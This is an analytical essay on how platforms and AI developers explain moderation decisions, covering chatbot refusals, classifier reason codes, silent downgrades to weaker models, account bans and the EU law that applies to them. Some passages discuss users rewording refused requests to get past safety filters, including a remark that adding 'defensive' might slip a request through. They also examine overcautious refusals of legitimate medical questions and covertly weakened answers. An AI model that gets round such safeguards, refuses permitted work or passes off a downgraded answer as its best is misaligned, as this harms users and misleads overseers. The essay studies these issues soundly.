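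Developers who appeal Apple's removal of their apps nearly always lose. MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) counts 26,224 appeals in 2024. Apple received 6,978 appeals in China and restored 78 apps there, and received 3,571 in the United States and restored 71. Most of the removals that developers appeal concern illegality or fraud, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. These appeals take up Apple reviewers' time, but a hopeless appeal does not put a fraudulent app back on sale. A separate complaint channel for business users in the EU received only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, according to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

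Apple also closed 146,747 developer accounts in 2024 for fraud and export-control reasons. A developer who uses rejections to test the rules therefore risks losing the account, and a website owner risks a search ranking that may have taken years to build. Someone with many throwaway social media accounts has much less to lose, so neither company's experience is a safe guide to how that person would use a detailed notice.

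Reddit moderators have for years explained removals to suspected spammers, who can open new accounts for free. In the data that Zhou and colleagues collected, nearly 540,000 removal explanations concerned spam or scams, a category that also covers begging and clickbait. The study counted a later violation only if moderators caught it, so the data don't show whether spammers with no later violations on record reformed or learned to avoid detection.

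### Public reports on influence operations

Platforms also publish reports on networks of fake accounts that governments and others use to manipulate public debate. The practice began after the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used American social media to influence the 2016 presidential election. François and douek trace it from a Facebook white paper in April 2017 to Twitter's public archive of such operations in October 2018. In between, Facebook removed a group of pages and accounts purely because the agency controlled them, and published samples of their posts.

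The companies worried about revealing too much. In March 2018 Reddit said it had kept relatively quiet because it did not want to "tip our hand too much while we are investigating". A report published after the accounts are gone gives the people who ran them less useful information, although it can still show them which habits exposed them.

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates the websites of European newspapers, kept opening new accounts and web addresses after Meta exposed it in 2022. This does not show that disclosure caused evasion, because the operators lost their accounts at about the same time as they could read about their mistakes. They would have needed new accounts even if Meta had published nothing.

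The evidence that publication deters operators is no better. François and douek note that no significant foreign campaign set out to disrupt the 2020 American election, unlike in 2016. But by then the platforms had also written rules against such operations and developed ways to investigate them, and either could explain the change.

Shared information can help defenders as well. In 2017, Facebook gave Twitter roughly 450 accounts from its investigation, and Twitter matched 22 of them to accounts on its own service. A network that works across several platforms is harder to hide if the platforms share what they find, which they can do without telling the public.

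### Trial and error, and the few experiments

Much of what looks like evasion of disclosed rules requires only that users see what was blocked. The chat filter on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces forbidden words with symbols and gives no reason. Kaushik and colleagues recorded about two million messages from more than 105,000 players and found that the filter had masked part of roughly 4% of the messages. They then followed 94 players whose messages it had masked before and found that these players kept rewording their messages and got better at it with practice.

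This kind of mask reveals more than most written notices would, because it shows the sender exactly which words the filter caught. The study had no comparison group whose messages the filter removed entirely, so it cannot show how much the masks helped players evade the filter. The researchers also chose the 94 players to catalogue their behaviour, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common that behaviour is. Threat reports from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also describe users who reworded refused requests and tried again.

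Few experiments vary the explanation itself. The closest is a 2020 trial by OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news sites, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Lang, writing for OpenWeb, reports that it covered 50,000 users and nearly half a million comments. When the software flagged a draft as breaking a site's guidelines, it prompted the writer to reconsider. One version of the message, quoted in Inquirer's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?*, told the writer to remove any inappropriate language. A control group saw no message, according to an article that Quiziosity Official (2020) reposted.

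About a third of the people who saw the message revised their comments, though not always for the better. Some tried to trick the system, "but not as much as we thought", said one person quoted in *Posting Content and Comments*, a design guide from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against hate. The guide recommends limiting how often a user can revise a comment and adding a delay between attempts. Both measures slow down someone searching for a wording that passes, and they inconvenience honest users very little.

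The trial suggests that most people who lose their temper in a comment section will not use a warning to work out how to evade moderation. It is weak evidence about dealers, who have money at stake. Users also received the message and a chance to edit together, so the trial can't separate the effect of knowing about the problem from the effect of a second try. The experiment by Hagenbach and Salas tested the effect of knowing about an algorithm more directly, but its participants were not trying to get forbidden content past a moderator.

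European law may make a better test possible if a platform uses the same filter everywhere but gives users specific reasons for removing their posts only in the EU. Reviewers could read random samples of the posts that the filter passed inside and outside the EU, before and after the notices began, and count the drug sales in each sample.

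## What AI developers tell users about refusals and bans

The chatbot told the nurse in one line that it could not help with drug doses. The model itself may have refused, or a separate classifier may have blocked the exchange. The company might have passed a more sensitive question to a less capable model, or closed her account if she had kept asking. AI companies explain some of these decisions much better than others.

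### When the model declines

A refusal that the model writes is ordinary text, so the user gets a reason only if the model includes one. The explanation therefore depends on how the company has trained the model to refuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build products on its Claude models, distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, which come with a signal that software can recognise.

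The constitution for Claude, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, requires Claude to be open about declining a request but not always to say why. Claude may not deliberately weaken an answer while implying that it is doing its best. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict the subjects it discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

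In its *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI promises the public "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind the models' behaviour, and says it provides this mainly through the document itself. Users can therefore read the published rules, but OpenAI does not promise a case-specific reason for every refusal. The October 2025 edition also tells the model to be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction. That sentence follows a remark about tasks beyond the model's abilities, so it is unclear how far it covers tasks the model could do but is not allowed to.

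OpenAI has moved towards explaining more. At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, the company said it had trained the model to tell users why it was refusing. A month later it changed the spec's refusal style to "safe completion", in which the model answers as much of a request as it safely can. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* predict that this will make responses near a safety limit more helpful and transparent. An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

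A partial answer can mislead a reader who takes it for a complete one. If a nurse asks at what dose a drug becomes dangerous and gets three paragraphs on tolerance in general, she needs to know that the model withheld the figures.

### Notice without reasons

Anthropic requires Claude to say when it is declining a request, but does not require it to say why. The rule is coherent because telling users about a refusal serves a different purpose from explaining it. A nurse who is told that Claude has declined her question is not misled into thinking she has an answer, and can call a pharmacist. The same notice gives a drug dealer almost no help, since he can already see that he did not get what he asked for.

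Giving a reason for a refusal can reveal more than the refusal alone. If a model says it declined because the question asked for an amount, a drug dealer may ask for a ratio instead. Sometimes the reason is itself dangerous information. For example, a model that refuses to correct a faulty nerve agent recipe should not explain which step is faulty.

This caution makes things harder for the nurse. She asked how fast tolerance falls and at what dose the danger begins. She can't tell from the one-line reply whether the model would have answered the first question on its own, or whether it would help to explain that she works at an addiction clinic and is writing a warning. She can only try different wordings, as a dealer would.

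A user whose request is blocked has no real way to appeal. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests pressing the thumbs-down button, or contacting support if a clearly benign request keeps getting blocked. Support asks for the exact message, the model, the time and a description of the task. These reports may improve the system for later users, but OpenAI does not promise to answer the original question. In a chat, a reason mainly helps the user ask a better second question.

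In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared a brief, unexplained denial with three longer styles, in one study of requests beyond a model's technical abilities and another of requests that violated its policies. Participants rated the brief denial as more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that steered them towards something else.

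In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Partial compliance, which means giving general information without details a person could act on, worked best. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's motive barely affected the ratings. The nine models in the study rarely gave partial answers by default, and six reward models, which score answers during training, scored them too low. Those models are now old, and OpenAI's safe completion aims to produce such answers.

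These results support giving partial answers more than giving reasons. The nurse would probably rather learn that tolerance can fall within days, and that her readers should keep naloxone at home, than get a perfect explanation of why the model left out the microgram figures. But these ratings don't show whether people noticed what was missing, so a partial answer that hides the omission might score as well as one that discloses it, or better. Neither study measured whether an adversarial user could extract more from a model that gives its reasons.

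### When a classifier blocks the exchange

Anthropic used to tell programmers only that a classifier had stopped the response. In an older version of its guide, Anthropic told them that it included no refusal message and that they had to write their own. Its interface now returns a reason code and a sentence of explanation with most classifier refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five codes:

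| Code | What the request might do | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Fall under another part of the usage policy | No |

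The sample explanation for a "cyber" refusal states only that the request could enable cyber harm. This is less than a case reason, because it names the policy area but not the words or facts that led to the refusal. If a refusal fits none of the named categories, the category and explanation fields are both empty. A question about fentanyl doses could well fall under "general_harms", the least informative of the five categories. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of the five, but gives no such warning for "reasoning_extraction".

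The refusal code goes to the programmer, who decides what to show the user. Anthropic recommends friendly refusal messages. A nurse using an app that her clinic bought may see the category, a polite apology or a generic error.

She may also look for the problem in the wrong place. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. A toxicology paper she attached could trigger a block even if her question was harmless. Naming the document would help her far more than the code does, and would help an adversarial user much less than naming the sentence that triggered the block.

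Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the user receives no output, and says it does so to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. It limits these charges to categories where it measures few false positives. The charges are an alternative to withholding reasons, because the company can give every user the same reason code while making repeated attempts more expensive. If each refused attempt cost one cent, a researcher would hardly notice the charge for a single mistaken refusal, but someone automating 100,000 attempts would pay $1,000. The deterrent depends on the price, though, and $1,000 would not deter a state-backed group.

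OpenAI's notices have become less specific in at least one case. Around the launch of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026, OpenAI listed "This content can't be shown" among its messages. It noted that some versions still used older wording, such as "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". Unlike the newer message, the older one identified the subject and showed that the decision was based on several conversations.

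OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, written for programmers, describes the error code "cyber_policy". OpenAI returns this code and temporarily cuts off access to the model when an organisation's suspicious activity passes certain unpublished thresholds. If the organisation labels each user with a separate identifier, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may restrict everyone, so a hospital's whole staff could lose access because of one colleague and be unable to tell from the code whose requests had caused it.

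OpenAI also gives everyone general advice on rewriting a blocked request. For cybersecurity, it suggests aiming for a defensive outcome and leaving out exploit details that outcome doesn't require. For biology, it suggests leaving out unnecessary procedural detail. An adversarial user who leaves out these details loses part of what he wanted, though he could just add the word "defensive" and lose nothing. OpenAI warns that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

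Google has disclosed a little of its detection signal. According to Google's 2025 documentation of its Gemini interface, programmers could see a rating for each of several kinds of harm, such as harassment or dangerous content, on a four-step scale from negligible to high. They could also adjust the blocking threshold for these categories, but not the protections against the worst material, such as content that endangers children. A programmer at the clinic could have learned that the filter rated the nurse's question as dangerous and set a more lenient threshold. Disclosing the signal makes sense here because Google lets its customers decide how strict these filters are, and keeps that decision for itself where a mistake would do the most damage.

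### When another model answers

A company can also let the conversation continue but pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic did this without telling users when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so someone using Fable 5 to build an AI system could unknowingly get answers from a less capable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document.

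AI researchers objected, and Anthropic changed course the day after the release. It said that flagged requests would visibly switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that programmers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said. The company kept the restriction itself, citing national security and its ban on using Claude to build competing systems.

Anthropic's constitution already prohibited Claude from passing off a weakened answer as its best. The silent switch arguably did not break that rule, because the company's software, rather than the model, chose which model answered. But it misled the reader in the same way. A rule about what a model may say does little for users unless the company also applies it to the system around the model.

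Downgrading answers without notice can make a filter harder to evade. A clear notice shows someone searching for wording that passes the filter which attempts failed. If he can't distinguish a downgraded answer from a poor one, his search slows down. But an honest researcher can't distinguish them either, and might publish a weaker model's results as Fable 5's. A nurse might trust a wrong figure because she thought it came from the company's best model. Once people learn that a company downgrades requests silently, they may also blame downgrading for every bad answer, much as TikTok users interpreted an outage as censorship.

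When a request to Fable is switched to another model, the Claude apps now notify the user and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Switching applies to requests about offensive cybersecurity, some AI development and a large share of biology questions that could serve good or bad ends, including toxicology. Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad". If a nurse's question about fentanyl set off the biology classifier, she would currently get an answer from Opus 5 and see that Opus 5 wrote it. She could also turn off automatic switching, and the conversation would then pause so that she could edit her question.

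Programmers have to switch this feature on. If they do, the response includes a marker that names both models and the category of the refusal. For about an hour after the refusal, Anthropic may send later messages in the conversation straight to the second model. Those answers carry no marker because no model has declined anything, but they still name the model that wrote them. Unless an app displays that name, a user could see one notice and then forget that later answers also came from the weaker model.

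OpenAI chose a weaker form of notice in September 2025, when it began testing a system that moves emotional or sensitive messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder pointed out that people would notice the change only if they asked. The next month, OpenAI described the same arrangement when it said it was sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to a newly updated model. A switch meant to provide better care is easier to defend than one meant to provide less capability, but notice on request helps only users who already suspect a switch. For its newer biology and cybersecurity checks, OpenAI has shown some users a message that lets them choose a faster but possibly less capable model.

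### Why companies hide the reasoning

The nurse might learn more from the reasoning trace than from any code. OpenAI shows users the trace only in summarised form, if at all. According to its Model Spec, this is because the trace may include unaligned content, such as reasoning about answers that would violate the spec, and because competitors could benefit from it.

Anthropic offers summaries of Claude's reasoning through its programming interface, but it blocks requests meant to extract the reasoning itself and does not pass them to another model. Its help page calls the relevant classifier a "distillation" classifier. Distillation means training one model on another's output, so Anthropic appears to be concerned in large part about competitors copying its models. Neither company's main argument is that reasoning traces would help people evade moderation.

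The block can affect platforms that use Claude to moderate posts. Anthropic warns that a request can trigger it just by asking for output with a field named "reasoning" or "trace". A platform that wanted to store a record of the reasoning with each removal would have to ask instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind the result. The nurse would find that easier to use in an appeal, although it may reflect less accurately how the decision was made.

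### Warnings and bans

Account bans resemble social media moderation most closely, because the user loses access to an existing account and can appeal to get it back. Anthropic's appeals page lists three kinds of grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violations of its terms of service. Banned users can log in to appeal, delete their account and, with some restrictions, export their data.

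Anthropic publishes the number of bans and appeals every six months. The percentages below follow from its figures:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
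| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed barely changed, so the higher success rate probably isn't due to users with hopeless cases choosing not to appeal. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The last column only approximates the overturn rate, because it is based on appeals filed, not appeals decided. Anthropic warns of slow replies, and if many of the 398,000 appeals were still waiting in June, the true rate was higher than 10.6%.

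A change in who gets banned could also explain the increase. Anthropic used to describe these bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but its description now also includes its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Suppose the usage policy still accounted for 52,000 appeals in early 2026, and that 1,700 of them succeeded, as before. Then 11.6% of the remaining 346,000 appeals would have succeeded, perhaps because people banned while travelling can easily prove where they live. The overall success rate would have tripled even if Anthropic had become no worse at judging whether people broke its usage policy.

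Anthropic could settle this by breaking down bans, appeals and reversals by reason, but it doesn't. The totals also leave out mistaken bans that nobody appealed. About 11 million banned users did not appeal. If 1% of them had done nothing wrong, that would be 110,000 users, more than twice as many as won their appeals. Many of the 11 million may be automated accounts with no one to appeal, but the figures don't show how many.

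OpenAI reversed a large batch of suspensions in June 2026, saying on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the status page's timeline, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm on 5 June and acknowledged the mistaken suspensions at 3:19 pm. At 4:09 pm it declared the affected services recovered, but it was still finding affected users that evening. By the next morning, it reported that it had restored their accounts and emailed them. It did not say on the status page how many people it had suspended or what had gone wrong.

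A general admission like this is useful because it tells people the suspension was not their fault, but it doesn't help those who can't tell whether it applies to them. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) believed his account had been banned in the mass suspension. He had appealed at once and lost, and he thought users who waited had got their accounts back. Support told him it could not override a final decision. A staff member in the thread first said the case probably needed an individual review, but later wrote that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it by hand.

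OpenAI may be right about this account. Outsiders can't judge, because neither Madbaron nor the staff member named the conduct behind the ban. If the original notice had given a reason specific to his case, Madbaron could have disputed it and would have had much less cause to think he was a victim of somebody else's software error.

Other notices name a subject without giving the facts. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, posted on the same forum, is by a user who says he had only used OpenAI's coding tool to edit web pages. His post can't establish whether the warning was wrong. But only a guilty user would know what conduct "cyber abuse" referred to, so an innocent one would have nothing specific to answer. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), another user reports that OpenAI's email mentioned only activity that its policies did not permit. After an appeal, OpenAI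 replied that the deactivation had been a mistake, but the user says access was never restored.

In November 2026, many more users reported losing their accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified complaints, some about subscriptions costing $200 a month. According to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a Chinese business news report, some users said they received no notice and lost access to their saved chats and work. OpenAI's help centre listed possible grounds for a ban, such as improper account sharing or getting around access restrictions, but the company did not publish the number of closures or the reason for them.

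OpenAI's support account replied that it could not handle appeals on a public forum because they involved account details. Privacy is a good reason not to discuss a person's conduct publicly, but it doesn't prevent the company from emailing that person an explanation of the ban or publishing how many accounts it closed for each reason.

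## Whether the law requires reasons for a model's refusal

If OpenAI closes a European user's account over what she typed and doesn't tell her why, it may be breaking the law. The one-line refusal that the nurse received is a harder case. EU lawmakers adopted the DSA shortly before ChatGPT came out, and they wrote it mainly for services that carry other people's content. Article 17 requires a statement of reasons only if three conditions hold:

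1. The company is a hosting service, meaning that it stores information provided by users at their request.
2. It acted because information the user provided was illegal or broke its terms.
3. It took one of the measures that the article lists, such as hiding a specific item, suspending all or part of the service, or closing the account.

### Whether ChatGPT is a hosting service

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) make the fullest argument that it is, in *Between search and platform*. They point to two things that users supply and OpenAI keeps. One is the prompt, which OpenAI stores so that the user can reread, share or continue a conversation later. The other is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with her own instructions and files. She clearly expects OpenAI to keep those instructions until she deletes them.

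The argument about prompts is weaker, because nobody opens a chatbot to store a question. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that a request for storage can be implicit, since the service can't hold a coherent conversation without keeping earlier messages. They note that the act's preamble mentions a "direct request" when it discusses making information public, but not when it discusses storage. Still, if an implied request is enough, many services that keep their customers' messages might count as hosts. The argument is more convincing for a saved chat history, which users value and can avoid by choosing a temporary chat.

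The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models fall outside the definition. Lorente and Gardhouse summarise the objection this way: users request text from a model but do not provide it, because the model writes it. Hacker's group cited a 2011 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose its status as a neutral host by promoting its sellers' offers. A company whose software writes the content is even less neutral. But the ruling concerned eBay's liability for its sellers' listings, so it is an imperfect guide to who must explain moderation decisions.

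Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers do not meet the definition, so the disagreement is about whether stored prompts and custom GPTs are enough to make ChatGPT a host. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) concludes that the DSA probably does not cover generative AI, because generative AI creates content instead of spreading other people's. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the question contentious and says the answer depends partly on how models store and provide prompts and answers.

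The most sensible reading is that OpenAI hosts custom GPTs, probably hosts saved chats and uploaded files, and does not host answers its model has not yet written.

### What a refusal restricts

After the chatbot declines the nurse's question, she can still read it in her chat history, copy it and send it again. Nobody else could see it even before the refusal. The refusal denies her an answer, which the chatbot would have provided. The DSA's definition of content moderation covers measures against information "provided by recipients of the service" (quoted in full in Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*), so it may not cover refusals. Stanusch and her colleagues call refusals "active moderation" in their own research, but they acknowledge that the regulatory position of chatbots is uncertain.

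A lawyer for the nurse would do better to argue from the prompt. The nurse provided it, and the company withheld part of its service after judging that the prompt broke its usage policy. Article 17 covers partial suspensions of service.

OpenAI's documents give this argument some support. *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that OpenAI typically responds to problematic content by warning the user or blocking the model's response. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counted warnings as suspensions of the service. If a warning is a suspension, a blocked response would seem to be one too, because unlike a warning, it withholds something from the user.

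But OpenAI may have chosen that category only because the EU's reporting template had no better place for warnings. "Suspension" normally means that someone loses access for a time, whereas the nurse can ask another question immediately. Article 17 also covers measures against a specific item separately, and only if they limit the item's visibility. Treating a single refused prompt as a suspended service would make that condition largely pointless.

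The argument is stronger if a separate classifier blocked the exchange, because the classifier is designed to detect a category of forbidden use. A refusal that the model writes may not involve a violation. For example, the model might decline to state a drug dose because its developer wants people to ask a pharmacist, even though the question breaks no rule. In that case the second condition fails as well.

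If a company locks a user out of its best model for a week because of her prompts, it has suspended part of the service in the ordinary sense of the word. She would have a much better claim to a statement of reasons than someone who received one refusal.

### Three disputes with the same company

Suppose ChatGPT refuses to answer the nurse's question about doses. OpenAI also takes down a public custom GPT she built to answer former patients' questions about tolerance, and later closes her account because of her questions about fentanyl.

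| | Refused question | Removed public GPT | Closed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI host something she provided? | Arguably, her saved prompts | Yes, her instructions and files | Probably, her saved chats, files and GPTs |
| Did it act because that material broke its terms? | Not always | Yes | Yes, if her prompts were the reason |
| Does Article 17 list the measure? | Probably not | Yes, as a limit on visibility | Yes, by name |
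| Claim to a statement of reasons | Weak | Strongest | Strong |

The creator of a removed GPT has the strongest claim to a statement of reasons because the GPT resembles a deleted post. Its creator wrote the instructions, and any registered user could find it in a public directory. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that public GPTs make ChatGPT an online platform under the Digital Services Act, which would normally also require OpenAI to run an internal complaint system. OpenAI already emails creators a link for appeals, according to its *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. Article 17 of the Act covers a loss of visibility as well as a deletion, so it could apply even if the creator can still use the restricted GPT privately.

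OpenAI has scheduled custom GPTs for retirement on 11 December 2026, with a later date for some organisations, and is moving their creators to plugins, which also combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. If users can publish their own plugins, the same reasoning will apply to those plugins.

The closed account matters most to the nurse, since she could lose years of saved work. Her right to an explanation depends on why OpenAI closed the account. Article 17 covers bans based on what a user wrote or uploaded, but not bans for opening an account in an unsupported country or failing to pay. A user banned without an explanation therefore can't tell whether the law entitles her to one.

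She would also have a fairly good claim if OpenAI stopped her from sharing a conversation, because the conversation includes her own prompts and the company would have limited who could see them.

### What ChatGPT's designation changes

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had held that status, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2026.

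The new obligations apply from about January 2027. OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to matters such as elections, public health and fundamental rights, every year and before it adds features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also reduce the risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

None of this requires OpenAI to explain a refusal to the person who received it. The added duties concern how the service works as a whole, while Article 17 applies to hosting services of any size. The designation doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a host, because the DSA classes search engines as intermediary services but doesn't specify which of the three types they are. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts because they store users' queries. Even if a court agreed, the nurse would have to show that a refusal restricts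 something she provided.

When the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", it meant an AI system that responds to prompts, partly by searching the web. Lorente and Gardhouse use "hybrid" to mean a cross between a search engine and a platform, so the shared word does not show that the Commission agrees with them.

It is unclear how far the new duties reach beyond search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that much of its use involves no web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too.

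If they are right, OpenAI might have to examine whether mistaken refusals restrict people's fundamental right to access information. Researchers could ask the company for refusal rates by subject and language. Stanusch and colleagues had to study this from outside by asking Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini about the 2024 European and American elections in ten languages, and they found major inconsistencies between languages. With OpenAI's data, a researcher might discover that ChatGPT refuses questions about overdoses far more often in Polish than in English. The nurse could cite that finding, although she still would not know why the model refused her.

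### How OpenAI and Anthropic read the law

OpenAI's report for 2025 covers five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, a developer forum, and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 covered ChatGPT only for closed accounts and the moderation of particular features, so including ChatGPT may not be an admission that the DSA applies to the whole chatbot. The 2024 report listed closing accounts, blocking shared links and search results, restricting GPTs, and removing forum posts, but it did not list refusals.

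OpenAI's general account of its enforcement, *Transparency & content moderation*, leaves them out too. It says that OpenAI "may notify" users of an enforcement action and the reasons for it, whereas Article 17, where it applies, normally requires notification. The page is written for users everywhere, so the cautious wording may only reflect the lack of such a duty in most countries.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers May to December 2025, says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. It reports on measures such as blocked web addresses and actions against accounts. It describes Claude's training and prompt classifiers as "safety-by-design" protections that apply to parts of the service outside the DSA. A refusal would normally come from the training or the classifiers.

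This division fits the wording of Article 17 reasonably well, but it can treat two consequences of the same event differently. Suppose a classifier flags the nurse's question, the service blocks the answer, and Anthropic closes her account after ten such flags. On Anthropic's reading, she would apparently have no right to reasons for the blocks but could have a right to reasons for the ban. A good explanation of the ban would have to identify the prompts that led to it, so she would learn about the blocks only after losing her account.

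Neither company's written overview gives the number of complaints, and both put their detailed figures in separate spreadsheets. Anthropic publishes totals of ban appeals, but these cover users worldwide and can't replace a count of EU complaints. Even that count would show little about refusals if the companies do not treat refusals as moderation.

Both companies have an interest in reading the law narrowly, and a regulator or court could disagree with them. Anthropic says its EU user numbers are well below the 45 million threshold, which exempts it from the extra duties but not from Article 17.

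### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not a service hosts content. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision under a contract or with her consent, she can demand human review, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

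In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that information about an automated decision must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. A dispute over a small sum can therefore raise the right to an explanation, but the company refused this customer because of an assessment of her as a person.

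An ordinary refusal usually depends on the text of the request, so a stranger who typed the nurse's question would probably have received the same reply. The nurse can rephrase the question or ask a pharmacist, and the refusal does not change her legal position. It is therefore unlikely to meet Article 22's threshold, even though no human took part.

A refusal comes closer to the threshold if it is based on a profile of the user. Suppose the chatbot wrongly infers from the nurse's questions that she is addicted to opioids and refuses to discuss any medicine with her for six months. That would be a lasting decision about her based on sensitive information, and she would have a serious argument under Article 22, particularly if she needed the service for work.

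An automatic ban could also fall under Article 22. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied the article to X's hidden restriction of Danny Mekić's account, which he used professionally. A programmer who depends on a coding model could make a similar argument. OpenAI could answer that its decisions are not fully automated, since it wrote in its report for 2024 that human reviewers typically identify the individual violations that can lead to a closed account. The success of that answer would depend on how much the reviewers actually decide.

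### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to a right to reasons from an AI system. It entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system to make the decision must provide this explanation, and it is not necessarily the company that built the system.

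The right to an explanation under the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and not to all of those. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Declining a question about a dangerous subject, such as fentanyl, does not by itself put a general chatbot on the list.

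A refusal could qualify if it decided something on the list. If a city's chatbot assessed benefit claims and rejected one, the claimant could ask the city for an explanation. A patient could ask a hospital for one if its emergency triage chatbot sent him home. The law covers the decision about the benefit or the treatment, though both people might simply say that an AI model refused them.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The postponement concerns an earlier chapter of the act, so a lawyer could argue that Article 86 took effect on the original date. But the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk.

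### What a duty to explain refusals would change

Under a rule modelled on Article 17, the chatbot would have to tell the nurse which policy it had applied, which part of her question fell under it and how she could challenge the decision. She might learn that it had refused because of the amounts and that she could still ask how quickly tolerance falls.

Companies have been slow to give reasons for refusals voluntarily. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the moderation policies of 14 online generative AI tools. The policies described moderation at length but usually lacked practical detail and were not specific about how users could appeal. A legal duty to give reasons would also create records that an auditor could check for mistakes, including those that users never report.

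The number of refusals is not a strong objection to requiring reasons. If each of ChatGPT search's 185.6 million EU users sent 100 prompts a month and the model refused 1% of them, OpenAI would have to give about six million explanations a day. Platforms already file more than three times as many a day in the EU's public database, and a chatbot can write an explanation in the same reply as the refusal.

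A better objection is that appeals, the main purpose of a statement of reasons, don't work well for chatbots. A post is still useful if it is restored after two months, but a nurse writing a warning tonight can't wait that long for an answer. A duty to give reasons would mainly help her with her next attempt, and it would equally help a dealer who can make a thousand attempts in an evening.

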